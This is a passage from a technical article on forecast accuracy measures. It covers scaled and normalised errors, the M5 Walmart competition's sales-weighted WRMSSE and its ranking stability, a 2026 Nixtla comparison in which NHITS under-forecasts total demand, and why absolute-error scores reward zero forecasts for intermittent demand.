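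The table below uses an invented product to show where such ratios come from. In every row, the forecast has an RMSE of 10 units a month over a 12-month test, and only the demand changes. The "past" figures come from the 12 months before the test, except in the last row. The naive error is a root mean square, as in RMSSE.

| Demand | Test mean | Past mean | Test range | Test standard deviation | Past naive error |
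|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 and 110 in turn, before and during the test | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a correctly forecast promotion month of about 700 in the test | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| The same, with one month of 700 in the past instead | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.04 |
| 99 and 101 in the past, 50 and 150 in the test | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 5.0 |
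| 90 and 110 in the past, 0 and 2 in the test | 10 | 0.10 | 5.0 | 10 | 0.50 |
| A new product: 10, 11 and 10 in its first three months, then 90 and 110 | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 10 |

Each denominator has a weakness. If the planner divides by the test mean, a near-zero mean raises the score a hundredfold, and the product would have no score if it sold nothing. A single spike in the test makes the range so large that the other eleven months hardly affect the score. The spike increases the standard deviation less, but still makes it about 17 times as large. The main advantage of the standard deviation is a clear reference point, because a flat forecast at the test mean always scores 1.

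The past mean isn't affected by a collapse in sales during the test, but it is out of date for a product that has grown, as the last row shows. Hewamalage and colleagues describe the same weakness when the level shifted suddenly in the past, and say that strong trends distort both the past mean and the test mean. They recommend naive errors for trending series, because these reflect the changes between periods rather than the level.

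The naive error is a poor divisor when sales vary much more in the forecast period than they did in the past. In the fourth row, the forecast is good, missing by 10 on a product that swings between 50 and 150, but its scaled error is 5 because past sales were almost flat. New products often have this problem, since a few months of history can contain only small changes. Davydenko and Fildes found that short series with small naive errors produced the outliers in their scaled scores. If past sales never changed, the denominator is zero and the scaled error is undefined.

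The naive error can also be too large, which makes the model's score look better than it should. This may have happened with the car maker. A naive forecast for the next six months should miss by at least as much as the naive forecast did from one month to the next in the past, so its RMSSE should be about 1 or more, but it was 0.547. Either orders varied less in the test year than before, or a few big jumps in the past inflated the denominators. A strong weekly pattern also inflates the denominator for daily sales, because yesterday's sales are a poor guide to today's.

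Zanotti (2025), in *The cost of ensembling*, avoided this by using sales on the same weekday a week earlier as the naive forecast for daily Walmart sales. For weekly sales from a group of online sellers, the naive forecast was the previous week's sales. A linear regression had an average RMSSE of 0.760 on the Walmart data and 6.535 on the online sellers' data, where a simple neural network scored 1.554. Zanotti suggests that the Walmart data were easier because the dataset is larger, it includes information on events such as holidays, and good model settings were already known. Calm histories followed by volatile sales would also produce an average as high as 6.5, but Zanotti didn't test this. New products can't be the reason, because the study excluded products with less than about two years of daily data or three years of weekly data.

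The choice of denominator affects a comparison of two models only when scores from different series are averaged. On a single series, both models' errors are divided by the same number, so the choice doesn't change which is lower. *A note on the MASE* makes the related point that dividing all of a series' errors by one number preserves the statistical properties that significance tests need.

### The error that remains when the forecast is perfect

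In the table, the denominators went wrong because demand changed. Slow sellers cause a separate problem even if demand never changes. Suppose again that customers buy independently and at random, one unit each, so that sales in a period follow a Poisson distribution, now with mean $m$. The perfect forecast is $m$, and its average squared error is the variance, which is also $m$. Over a long test the mean of the sales is close to $m$, which gives

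$$\text{NRMSE}=\frac{\sqrt{m}}{m}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}$$

This is the lowest expected NRMSE a model can have. It is 0.1 for a product that sells an average of 100 units per period and 2 for one that averages 0.25, or one unit every four periods. If every customer bought four units at a time, with average sales unchanged, the variance would be four times as large and both minimums would double.

For RMSSE the denominator contains the change from one period to the next. Sales in two periods are independent and each has variance $m$, so their difference has variance $2m$:

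$$\text{RMSSE}=\sqrt{\frac{m}{2m}}=\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}}\approx 0.71$$

A perfect forecast scores about 0.71 on both slow and fast sellers because the mean cancels out. The same score holds for any demand that varies independently around a constant mean, because the variance also cancels. Hyndman (2006), in *Another Look at Forecast Accuracy Metrics for Intermittent Demand*, recommended the absolute-error version, MASE, for products with many periods of zero sales.

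RMSSE also has a problem with slow sellers if the history is short. A product that sells 0.25 units a month on average has a 5% chance of selling nothing for 12 months, and in that case its RMSSE is undefined. In a catalogue with 900 such products, that would affect about 45.

Dividing by the range of sales is more like dividing by the naive error than by the mean. In a 12-month test of a product that sells 100 units a month, the best and worst months are typically about 33 units apart, so a perfect forecast scores about 0.3. A product that sells 0.25 units a month typically sells one unit in a few months and none in the rest, so its range is 1 and a perfect forecast scores about 0.4. Slow sellers alone therefore can't explain Holt-Winters' average of 10.54 in Company E, which requires forecasts that miss by many times the product's range.

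### Nine hundred slow sellers and one hundred fast ones

In a catalogue where 900 items sell 0.25 units each per period and 100 items sell 100 units each, the slow items make up 225 of the 10,225 units sold, or 2%. With perfect forecasts, the mean NRMSE is (900 × 2 + 100 × 0.1)/1,000, or 1.81, and the slow items account for 99% of it.

Now suppose that either the RMSE on the fast items doubles from 10 to 20 or the model forecasts zero for every slow item.

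| Score | Perfect forecasts | Error on fast items doubles | Zero forecast for slow items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean NRMSE | 1.81 | 1.82 (+0.6%) | 2.02 (+12%) |
| Mean RMSSE | 0.707 | 0.778 (+10%) | 0.782 (+11%) |
| Volume-weighted NRMSE | 0.142 | 0.240 (+69%) | 0.147 (+4%) |
| Pooled RMSE | 3.20 | 6.34 (+98%) | 3.21 (+0.3%) |

Doubling the error on products that make up 98% of sales barely changes the mean NRMSE. A retailer could miss this small change because the scores of the slow items also vary by chance. For example, suppose a slow item's forecast equals its true average demand of 0.25 units a month. Over a 12-month test, its NRMSE is 1.7 if it happens to sell one unit in each of three months, but 3.9 if it sells only one unit all year.

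Mean RMSSE is more balanced in this example only because it gives each item the same floor. It still counts every item equally, however many units it sells, so the slow-selling items make up 90% of the total. That is reasonable for a planner who has to keep all thousand items in stock, but misleading for one who books trucks.

Average NRMSE is hard to compare between companies for the same reason. If half of the thousand items were slow instead of 90%, perfect forecasts would score 1.05 instead of 1.81. A company with a larger share of slow products therefore looks worse at forecasting even if its forecasts are perfect. The length of the forecast period also affects the score. An item that sells 0.25 units a day sells 7.5 in 30 days, so a perfect forecast's NRMSE falls from 2 to 0.37 when the company forecasts months instead of days.

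An average of per-series NRMSEs is informative when the products sell in similar volumes and the periods have the same length, because the floors (the scores a perfect forecast would get) are then nearly equal. In a mixed catalogue, planners can group products by past volume and average within each group. If the errors on the fast sellers doubled, their group's average would rise from 0.1 to 0.2, while the slow group's would stay at 2. Planners can also compare each average with its floor to see how much the forecasts could improve. The fast group's 0.2 is twice its floor, but the slow group's 2 is already the best possible score. Without groups, the mean NRMSE of a catalogue like this one is close to twice the share of slow sellers for any good model.

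## The M5 competition: weighting Walmart's errors by sales value

An unweighted average of scaled errors gives every item the same influence, however much money it brings in. The M5 competition of 2020, a successor to the 1982 M-Competition, also used scaled errors, but its organisers weighted them by sales in dollars. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) describes the design and results. Walmart supplied daily unit sales from January 2011 to June 2016 for 3,049 products in ten stores in California, Texas and Wisconsin. Each product in each store had its own series, for a total of 30,490. The teams also received prices and a calendar of holidays and events, and had to forecast the next 28 days.

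The contest ran from March to June on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, and 5,507 teams took part. Until the end of May, a public leaderboard showed the teams their scores on one 28-day period. The organisers then released the sales for that period and asked for forecasts of the following 28 days, this time without feedback. Only this second period counted towards the final ranking and the $50,000 in prizes.

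A retailer also needs forecasts for whole departments, stores and states, and these should equal the sum of the item forecasts. The teams therefore submitted only the 30,490 product-store forecasts, and the organisers summed them to get forecasts for eleven higher levels of aggregation.

| Level | One series for each | Number of series |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Total of all products and stores | 1 |
| 2 | State | 3 |
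| 3 | Store | 10 |
| 4 | Category (foods, household, hobbies) | 3 |
| 5 | Department | 7 |
| 6 | State and category | 9 |
| 7 | State and department | 21 |
| 8 | Store and category | 30 |
| 9 | Store and department | 70 |
| 10 | Product | 3,049 |
| 11 | Product and state | 9,147 |
| 12 | Product and store | 30,490 |
| | All levels | 42,840 |

### From RMSSE to WRMSSE

The score starts with the RMSSE of each of the 42,840 series over the 28 days. The organisers calculated its denominator using only the history from each series' first sale onwards. Many products went on sale after January 2011, and their series contain only zeros before their first sale. The naive forecast is exactly right on those days, so including them would make the denominator too small. For a product launched halfway through the data, the RMSSE would be about 41% too high.

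The next step is a weight for each series. The organisers multiplied units by prices over the last 28 days before the test and took each series' share of the total dollar sales. Every level contains the same sales, only grouped differently, so the shares within each level add up to 1. Dividing them by 12 gives all levels equal weight:

$$w_i=\frac{1}{12}\cdot\frac{\text{dollar sales of series }i}{\text{total dollar sales}},\qquad \text{WRMSSE}=\sum_{i=1}^{42{,}840}w_i\,\text{RMSSE}_i$$

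The weighted RMSSE (WRMSSE) is therefore an average of twelve level scores, each of which is a sales-weighted average of RMSSEs. Lower is better.

### What the weights imply

The single series for total sales accounts for one twelfth of the score, as much as all 30,490 product-store series together. The nine upper levels contain only 154 series but account for 75% of the score.

Within a level, an expensive item can count for more than a cheap one that sells many more units. Suppose a store sells 60 bottles of water a day at $1 and 10 packs of nappies at $14. The nappies bring in $140 of the $200, so they get 70% of the item-level weight, although water makes up 86% of the units. WRMSSE also divides each item's RMSE by the naive forecast's error, which is about 11 bottles for the water and 4.5 packs for the nappies if customers buy both at random around a steady average. An extra unit of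 RMSE on the nappies therefore adds 5.7 times as much to the score as an extra unit on the water. An error measured in dollars would count it 14 times as much, because a pack costs 14 times as much as a bottle.

Prices do not affect the error in the store's total because the aggregated series count units. Forecasting one bottle too many shifts the total as much as forecasting one pack too many. Water sales vary more from day to day, so water accounts for most of the random error in the total, although it has only 30% of the item-level weight.

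The totals also make the score very sensitive to errors that all items share. Suppose a retailer has 10,000 items that each sell one unit a day on average, independently and at random. A perfect forecast has an RMSE of 1 on each item and 100 on the total. If every forecast is 5% too low, the item RMSE rises only to 1.001, but the forecast of the total is 500 units too low and its RMSE rises to 510. If total sales typically change by 2,000 units from one day to the next, the RMSSE of the total rises from 0.05 to 0.255. With equal level weights, the item-level score would have to fall by 0.205 to offset this, but it is already at 0.71, the minimum for random demand.

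### Large gains on the totals, small ones on the items

The best of the organisers' 24 benchmarks fitted an exponential smoothing model to each product-store series and added up the forecasts. Only 415 teams, or 7.5%, beat it. The winner, YeonJun Im, an undergraduate in South Korea, trained 220 models with LightGBM, a program that builds decision trees, and averaged the forecasts of six of them for each series. The winning WRMSSE was 0.520, which was 22.4% lower than the benchmark's.

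| Forecast | Total | Store and department | Product | Product and store | All twelve levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | 0.199 | 0.573 | 0.966 | 0.884 | 0.520 |
| Runner-up | 0.186 | 0.594 | 1.023 | 0.907 | 0.528 |
| 48th place | 0.359 | 0.600 | 0.956 | 0.879 | 0.576 |
| Exponential smoothing | 0.426 | 0.728 | 1.012 | 0.915 | 0.671 |
| Seasonal naive | 0.560 | 0.888 | 1.223 | 1.176 | 0.847 |
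| Croston's method | 0.900 | 0.983 | 1.083 | 0.926 | 0.957 |

The winner's error was 53% below the benchmark's on the total but only 3.4% below it on the product-store series. The 154 series in the upper levels accounted for 94% of the winner's lead. The top 50 teams improved on the benchmark by an average of 40% on the total and about 3% on the three item levels.

The team in 48th place scored better than the winner on all three item levels, which contain 42,686 of the 42,840 series, but worse on all nine upper levels. One of the benchmarks was Croston's method, a standard choice for products that rarely sell. It forecasts the size of sales and the gaps between them separately, which produces a flat line that misses the weekly pattern. The seasonal naive forecast beat it by 11.5% overall but was 27% worse on the product-store series, where the weekly pattern is hard to see among random sales.

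Makridakis and colleagues also ranked the methods on every series by RMSSE and averaged the ranks, so that each series counted equally. The winner came 13th on this measure and the runner-up 47th, behind the exponential smoothing benchmark. In the previous competition, M4, the top five by average error had also been the top five by average rank. The organisers concluded that the M5 winners had concentrated on expensive, fast-selling products and so forecast the rest less accurately. This doesn't explain the result of the runner-up, Matthias Anderer, who was also 48th or 49th among the top 50 on each item level when the organisers weighted products by sales value. Anderer's advantage was on the totals, and came from multiplying the item forecasts by factors chosen to match a neural network's forecasts for the top five levels.

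In *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, Kolassa (2021) counted wins against the exponential smoothing benchmark. The winner had the lower mean squared error on 58.5% of the series, and the runner-up, Anderer, on only 6.7%. Kolassa attributes the second figure partly to Anderer submitting only whole numbers. Rounding does little harm to a forecast of 40 units, but it turns a forecast of 0.3 into zero. The benchmark beat all five prizewinners on 19.3% of the series.

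### Would the ranking hold on similar data?

In *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition*, Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues (2021) tested how much the ranking depended on the particular series and days in the contest. They split the product-store series at random into two halves of 15,245, added up each half into its own twelve levels, and ranked the leading teams on each. They measured rank stability as the correlation between the two rankings, averaged over 76 such splits.

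They did this for WRMSSE and for other scores. The unweighted versions give equal weight to all levels and to all series within a level. The weighted versions use the M5 weights. SMAPE, a variant of the percentage error, divides each absolute error by the average of forecast and demand. They also compared the rankings for the first 14 and last 14 days of the test.

| Score | Two halves of the series, top 5 teams | Two halves, top 50 teams | First and last 14 days, top 50 teams |
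|---|---|---|---|
| WRMSSE | 0.29 | 0.56 | −0.14 |
| RMSSE, unweighted | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| MASE, unweighted | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| WAPE of each series, unweighted | 0.83 | 0.88 | −0.07 |
| SMAPE, unweighted | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| SMAPE, weighted | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.12 |
| MAE, unweighted | 0.74 | 0.64 | −0.18 |
| MAE, weighted | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.04 |

WRMSSE had the lowest stability among the top 5 teams and among the top 50 here. Hewamalage and colleagues conclude that weighting by sales value reduces the stability of every measure. Their figures support this for RMSSE, MASE and SMAPE, but weighting MAE lowered its stability among the top 5 and raised it among the top 10, 20 and 50. They recommend weighted MAE because it is fairly stable and, as an error in dollars, easy to interpret. But their formula multiplies each series' MAE by its share of dollar sales, whereas an error in dollars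 would require multiplying by the price. A fast seller therefore adds more to the score both because its errors are large and because its weight is large.

The level of aggregation affected the stability of the rankings more than the weights did. With the M5 weights, the RMSSE rankings of the two halves correlated at 0.93 on each of the three item levels and at 0.60 to 0.80 on the upper levels. The combined score was less stable than any single level, probably because the levels favoured different teams. Taking a plain average of all 42,840 series instead gave a stability of 0.96 or higher for all four unitless measures. The 154 upper series hardly affect that average, so a retailer would learn little about its totals.

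The rankings for different days were even less consistent. For WRMSSE, teams that did well in the first 14 days did slightly worse than others in the last 14. The correlation between the two halves was 0.24 on the total alone and 0.74 on the product-store series. Some of the change may come from differences between short-range and longer-range forecasts, since the first half is nearer to the forecast date.

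These figures probably make WRMSSE look somewhat worse than it is. The researchers selected the 50 leading teams by their WRMSSE in the contest, so the teams' scores all fell between 0.520 and 0.576. Small changes in the data can reorder teams this close together, and the other measures were not used to select the teams. Stability also doesn't prove that a score is useful, since, as the researchers point out, ranking the models alphabetically would be perfectly stable.

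Ma and Fildes (2021), in *The performance of the global bottom-up approach in the M5 accuracy competition*, tested how scores depend on the dates by scoring two LightGBM models on five 28-day periods, the final test period and the four before it. They trained both models on all the product-store series. One used recent sales and forecast one day at a time, feeding each forecast into the next. The other forecast all 28 days without recent sales.

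On the product-store series, the first model beat the second in all five periods. On the total, the order depended on the month. The first model scored 0.213 in the public leaderboard period and 0.537 in the final one, while the second scored 0.565 and then 0.188. The second model's overall WRMSSE was 0.510 in the final period, which would have won the contest, but 0.652 a month earlier.

A third model forecast the 70 store-department series and divided the results among products by their recent shares of sales. Its WRMSSE was worse than that of the winner's method in the final period, 0.567 against 0.518 in the researchers' rerun, but better in each of the four earlier periods. Over all five, its average was 0.563, compared with 0.584 for the winner's method. Ma and Fildes call the final ranking "somewhat of a lottery". The fourth-placed team had scored between 0.509 and 0.656 in its own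 tests on the earlier periods, and its members were surprised to finish so high.

### Arguments over the score

The organisers chose squared errors because many of the series contain mostly zeros. Absolute errors favour the median, which is zero for any product that sells on fewer than half of the days. A team could then score well by forecasting no sales, which is useless to a shop that has to reorder. Hewamalage and colleagues multiplied each team's forecasts by the constant between 0 and 2 that gave the lowest error in the test. On the product-store series, the best constant for SMAPE was 0 for every team. RMSSE favours the average instead, and it can be calculated for any product whose past sales changed at least once. Scoring the totals also helps reveal bias, because a bias too small to see on single items becomes obvious when thousands of them are added up.

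In the same experiment, multiplying the product-store forecasts by the best constants hardly changed the WRMSSE ranking, with a correlation of 0.98 between the old and new orders. For the total, the correlation was 0.62. A team can therefore move a long way up the ranking for the total by getting one multiplier right, whether through a good model or a lucky guess.

The organisers weighted errors by sales value because, they argue, a retailer gains most from accurate forecasts of the series that bring in the most revenue. Revenue is easy to calculate, but it doesn't measure profit or the cost of running out of stock. They acknowledge that they had no figures for Walmart's operating costs and could not convert the gains in accuracy into savings.

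Slow sellers have little influence on the score. A product that sold nothing in the 28 days before the test has a weight of zero, so its forecast affects the score only through the totals. Kolassa argues that this may not cost a shop much, because shops often have to order in packs. If a product sells 3 units a week, a forecast of 4 is better than a forecast of 6, but a shop that can only order packs of 8 and has none in stock will order one pack either way. Of 929 products at a European retailer, only 168 could be ordered singly, and the most common pack held 12. The argument is weaker for promotions, when a shop sells many packs, and doesn't apply to expensive spare parts, which depots buy one at a time.

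Equal weights for the twelve levels are harder to justify. The organisers say that the contest served no particular decision, so they had no reason to favour any level. But a manager who restocks shelves needs forecasts for each product in each store, and that level gets only one twelfth of the weight, while nine of the twelve levels are sums over many products. Someone else might reasonably have chosen six levels or three, which would have given the forecast of total sales more weight.

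Hewamalage and colleagues looked for a compromise using only the total and the product-store series. The ranking of the top 50 teams stayed nearly as stable as with the product-store series alone until the total's weight passed about 0.05. For the top 10 teams, the limit was about 0.18. Even at a weight of 0.05, the total counts about 1,500 times as much as an average product-store series. The researchers chose these weights after seeing the M5 results, so another retailer would have to find its own.

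The dependence on a single month is easier to fix by scoring forecasts over several test periods, as Ma and Fildes recommend for future competitions. That would make contests longer or require organisers to hold back more data, but a company with its own sales history can easily do this. The broad result of the M5 doesn't seem to depend on the month. In Ma and Fildes' tests, the LightGBM models beat the simpler regressions on the product-store series in all five periods, and Kolassa doubts that luck alone explains how well tree-based models did in the contest.

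Training a model on WRMSSE is also difficult. Ma and Fildes explain why by splitting the squared error of a total into two parts. The first is the sum of the items' own squared errors, which training on single items reduces. The second comes from the covariances between items' errors, which are positive when two forecasts tend to be too high or too low on the same days. Training on single items ignores this part, which can be large because 30,490 series form 465 million pairs. If all the items had errors of equal size with an average correlation of only 0.001, the RMSE of the total would be 5.6 times as large as with independent errors.

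None of the five prizewinners trained their models on WRMSSE. Three used loss functions derived from the Tweedie distribution, which suits sales data with many zeros, one used a Poisson loss, and Anderer wrote an asymmetric one. Changing the loss can also improve one score and worsen another. *Hierarchical Time Series Forecasting Via Latent Mean Encoding* reports results for the same neural network trained on the Walmart data with two different losses. With squared error, the network had a WRMSSE of 0.620 and a daily RMSE of 2.146. With a loss based on the negative binomial distribution, which describes counts, the WRMSSE was worse, at 0.634, but the daily RMSE was better, at 2.091.

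## Five models on the Walmart data in 2026: first on one score, last on another

In September 2026, different scores again put models in different orders on the M5 data, this time with five models that hadn't been tuned for a contest. Sprangers, Mergenthaler Canseco and colleagues (2026), in *The Nixtlaverse*, describe the open-source forecasting libraries of their employer, the San Francisco company Nixtla. They ran the five models on all 30,490 product-store series, with default or fixed settings, to show that forecasts from different libraries can go through the same evaluation. They say that their table doesn't rank the methods.

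The simplest model was the seasonal naive forecast, with a season of one week. AutoETS automatically picks a form of exponential smoothing for each series. Croston's method came from another group's library. The M5's winning entry used LightGBM, but here its only inputs were the sales 7, 14 and 28 days earlier, the day of the week and the month. NHITS is a neural network that two of the paper's co-authors helped design. It used the previous 56 days of sales and trained for 1,000 steps to minimise absolute error, its default loss.

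The researchers refitted each model at three dates, 28 days apart, and forecast 28 days from each. MASE and RMSE are plain averages over series and dates, and MASE here is scaled by the seasonal naive forecast's past errors. WRMSSE, the contest's sales-weighted score over twelve levels of aggregation, covers only the last date because the contest defined its weights for one test period. The last column is a model's total forecast from the last date divided by the units sold.

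| Model | MASE | RMSE | WRMSSE | Forecast total / actual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHITS | 0.874 | 1.421 | 1.888 | 0.70 |
| AutoETS | 1.050 | 1.382 | 0.673 | 0.99 |
| Croston's method | 1.073 | 1.412 | 0.957 | 1.03 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.196 | 1.781 | 0.847 | 0.99 |
| LightGBM | 1.568 | 1.534 | 1.045 | 1.06 |

NHITS has the best MASE, 17% below that of AutoETS, and the worst WRMSSE, 2.8 times that of AutoETS. Its forecasts add up to 70% of what customers bought. AutoETS is best on both RMSE and WRMSSE. LightGBM is last on MASE, and the seasonal naive forecast is last on RMSE but second on WRMSSE.

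The seasonal naive forecast and Croston's method have exactly the same WRMSSE here as they did as contest benchmarks, and AutoETS is within 0.002 of the contest's exponential smoothing benchmark. The last date is therefore almost certainly the start of the contest's test period, so the other scores can also be compared with the contest's. LightGBM scored 1.045 here, while the contest winner scored 0.520 with it, which shows how much the score depends on inputs and settings.

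### How firm the reversal is

Sprangers and colleagues checked whether the order depended on which products were in the data. They drew 2,000 random samples of whole series and recalculated MASE for each. The 95% interval was 0.856 to 0.906 for NHITS and 1.028 to 1.084 for AutoETS. Only the intervals of AutoETS and Croston's method overlapped.

A neural network's forecasts also differ slightly each time it trains, because training starts from random values. Three more training runs of NHITS changed its average MASE by at most 0.002. Its WRMSSE stayed between 1.732 and 1.888, and its forecasts totalled between 66% and 73% of demand.

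Between 11.7% and 16.7% of the NHITS forecasts were negative, which makes no sense for sales. Replacing them with zero lowered the WRMSSE of NHITS only from 1.888 to 1.885 and changed no model's rank. The negative values must have been small, and they can't explain the missing 30%.

None of these checks covers the choice of month, and Ma and Fildes found that WRMSSE can vary a good deal from one month to the next. But NHITS is 0.84 behind the next-worst model, and its forecasts totalled only 66% to 70% of demand at all three dates. The researchers also had no commercial reason to make their own company's neural network look bad.

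The shortfall barely affects the per-series RMSE, on which NHITS ranks third, only 3% behind AutoETS. In the earlier example of a retailer with 10,000 items that each sell about one unit a day at random, forecasting 0.7 for each raises an item's RMSE only from 1 to 1.044, but raises the total's RMSSE from 0.05 to 1.5. WRMSSE includes such totals, while the RMSE column covers only single items.

### One item that sells on three days in ten

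The probable cause is the loss on which NHITS trained. Take an item that sells nothing on 70% of days and 10 units on the other 30%. Its mean demand is 3 units a day. Its median is 0, because it sells nothing on more than half of the days. For any forecast $f$ between 0 and 10,

$$\text{MAE}=0.7f+0.3(10-f)=3+0.4f$$

$$\text{RMSE}=\sqrt{0.7f^2+0.3(10-f)^2}=\sqrt{21+(f-3)^2}$$

| Forecast | MAE | RMSE |
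|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 5.48 |
| 1 | 3.4 | 5.00 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 4.58 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 5.00 |

Raising the forecast by one unit increases the miss by one unit on seven days in ten and reduces it by one on the other three. MAE therefore rises with every unit and is lowest at a forecast of 0. With squared errors, raising the forecast from 0 to 1 reduces the error by 19 on a day with a miss of 10 and increases it by only 1 on a day with a miss of 0. The average squared error keeps falling until the forecast reaches the mean.

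If a shop stocks a hundred such items and their sales are independent, the forecasts with the lowest MAE add up to zero, although the shop sells 300 units a day on average and a day with no sales is practically impossible. Forecasting 3 for each item gives a total of 300, which has an RMSE of about 46, compared with about 303 for the total of zero.

Scaling doesn't help, because MASE and WAPE divide the errors of every forecast for an item by the same number.

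If an item has a steady average and independent customers, its median daily sales are zero whenever the average is below about 0.69 units a day. For fast sellers, the median and the mean are nearly equal. A model trained on absolute error should therefore be about right on fast sellers and far too low on slow ones. Its total would then fall between zero and the true figure, as with NHITS.

Sprangers and colleagues say their results are consistent with this explanation but that they didn't prove it. That would have required retraining NHITS on a loss that doesn't target the median, such as squared error, and changing nothing else. The limit of 1,000 training steps may also have contributed. Still, one would expect a model trained to predict the median to fall short at every date and in every training run, while insufficient training alone would not obviously push errors in one direction.

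The default loss and the default score reinforced each other. The researchers could get MASE and RMSE for all five models with one command, while WRMSSE needed separate code to join the forecasts to the product hierarchy and run the contest's own evaluation. A team that checked only MASE would have bought 30% too little stock. Dividing total forecasts by total sales takes one line of code and would have revealed the problem.

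### When forecasting nothing wins

A model that always forecasts zero is the extreme case. Prestwich, Rossi and colleagues (2013), in *Mean-Based Error Measures for Intermittent Demand Forecasting*, compared it with simple exponential smoothing and a variant of Croston's method on simulated demand. Each simulation ran for 100,000 periods. "Lumpy" in the table means that a sale can be for many units, while in the other rows nearly every sale is for one unit. In the last row, sales come in streaks because a period with a sale is followed by another with probability 0.7, and the same probability applies to periods without a sale.

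| Demand | MAE: Croston | MAE: smoothing | MAE: zero | MSE: Croston | MSE: smoothing | MSE: zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales in 20% of periods | 0.318 | 0.321 | 0.201 | 0.163 | 0.169 | 0.202 |
| Sales in 50% | 0.500 | 0.499 | 0.500 | 0.256 | 0.263 | 0.500 |
| Sales in 20%, lumpy | 1.232 | 1.257 | 0.772 | 6.83 | 7.10 | 7.36 |
| Sales in 50%, lumpy | 2.287 | 2.380 | 1.938 | 15.6 | 16.0 | 19.0 |
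| Sales in 50%, in streaks | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.499 | 0.264 | 0.245 | 0.499 |

The zero forecast has the lowest MAE in three of the five rows, by up to 37%, and the highest MSE in all five. When an item sells one unit in exactly half of the periods, every forecast between 0 and 1 has an expected MAE of 0.5, so the second row is a three-way tie and MAE can't help choose a model.

Prestwich and colleagues also count the last row against MSE, because it puts exponential smoothing ahead of Croston's method. They had decided beforehand that any sound measure should put Croston's method first, exponential smoothing second and a forecast of zero last, since practitioners have long preferred Croston's method for such items. But when sales come in streaks, recent sales help to predict the next period. A constant forecast of 0.5, the true long-run average, would have an MSE of 0.25, and exponential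 smoothing did slightly better. MSE seems to have ranked the methods correctly here, and the mistake was to assume a fixed order.

Absolute error has the same effect on real data. In *When Does Pooling Pay?*, Bai and Chu (2025) tested models on five public collections of sporadic demand with over 19,000 series, and they warn that absolute-error scores can reward the all-zero forecast. *Feature-based intermittent demand forecast combinations* (2022) notes that a flat zero is frequently the best forecast by MAE when demand is highly intermittent. Zanotti chose RMSSE for product-level retail sales for this reason. Zero forecasts for all slow sellers would leave a shop with none in stock, although the right stock level also depends on the costs of surplus and shortage.

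### Choosing the score before the forecasts

Tilmann Gneiting drew a general rule from this kind of result in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009). He simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset price and compared three forecasters. A "statistician" knew the process that generated the prices and forecast the true mean for each day. An "optimist" always forecast 5, and a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05.

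| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |

The relative error divides the miss by the forecast instead of the outcome, so high forecasts do well on it. The statistician knows everything there is to know about the next day's price but still loses on three of the four scores, twice to the pessimist, who always forecasts the same tiny number. The statistician forecasts the mean, but if the statistician had known that absolute error would be the score, the best forecast would have been the median, which is 0.455 times the mean. Its absolute error is 0.86, well below the pessimist's 0.96.

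Gneiting concludes that asking for "a forecast" and then applying some score to it isn't a meaningful test. Whoever asks for the forecasts must first either announce the score, so that forecasters can work out the best answer to it, or name the quantity they want, such as the mean or the median, and use a score that is *consistent* with it. A score is consistent with a quantity if nobody can expect a better score by reporting something else. Squared error is consistent with the mean and absolute error with the median. The percentage error, which 44% of respondents in a 2007 business survey used, favours forecasts even lower than the median.

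Researchers often ignored this rule. Gneiting counted 32 papers in the 2008 volume of the *International Journal of Forecasting* that compared forecasts by an average score. Of these, 21 used squared error, 10 absolute error, 8 percentage error and 4 something else. The counts add up to more than 32 because some papers used more than one measure.

Gneiting recommends that contests tell participants the score in advance, and that a contest with several scores accept a different forecast for each. Kolassa's commentary on the M4 competition, *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure* (2020), takes up the argument. It argues that people who want to use several measures need several forecasts for the same series and day, and that a model judged on MAE should also be trained on it. In the section on error measures in *Forecasting* (2020), a large review of the field,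 Kolassa writes that scoring one forecast on several measures "usually makes no sense".

By this standard the M5 was well designed, since its organisers announced a single score at the start. In the Nixtla experiment, the training objective did not always match the score. NHITS was trained to minimise absolute error and did well on it, but it was not trained for WRMSSE.

There are two objections to so strict a rule. The first is practical, because a company often needs one forecast that is reasonably good for purchasing, staffing and finance. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that Kolassa's argument doesn't hold in that case, and that scoring the same forecasts on several measures is a sensible check. Gneiting's position partly allows this, since it accepts several measures if all are consistent with the same target. A company that wants to forecast the mean could use squared errors in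 both units and money.

The other objection comes from a large study by Koutsandreas and others, *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures*, which ranked methods by many measures and found only small discrepancies between the rankings. According to Hewamalage and colleagues' summary, training on one measure and testing on another also had little effect on accuracy. That should hold wherever outcomes spread evenly around their average, because the mean and the median are then equal. Monthly totals for a whole product category may be spread this way, but daily sales of one product in one shop are not. The further their median lies below the mean, the more a mismatch between the training and test measures worsens the score.

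### Medians don't add up

Kolassa's *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) shows that scoring by absolute error conflicts with a retailer's need for shop forecasts that add up to the regional forecast. Its example uses two products with the same skewed demand, each with a mean of 2 and a median of 1.678.

| Forecast of the two products together | Mean | Median |
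|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two separate forecasts | 4 | 3.356 |
| Best forecast of the total, products independent | 4 | 3.672 |
| Best forecast of the total, products tend to sell on the same days | 4 | 3.420 |
| Best forecast of the total, products tend to sell on different days | 4 | 3.828 |

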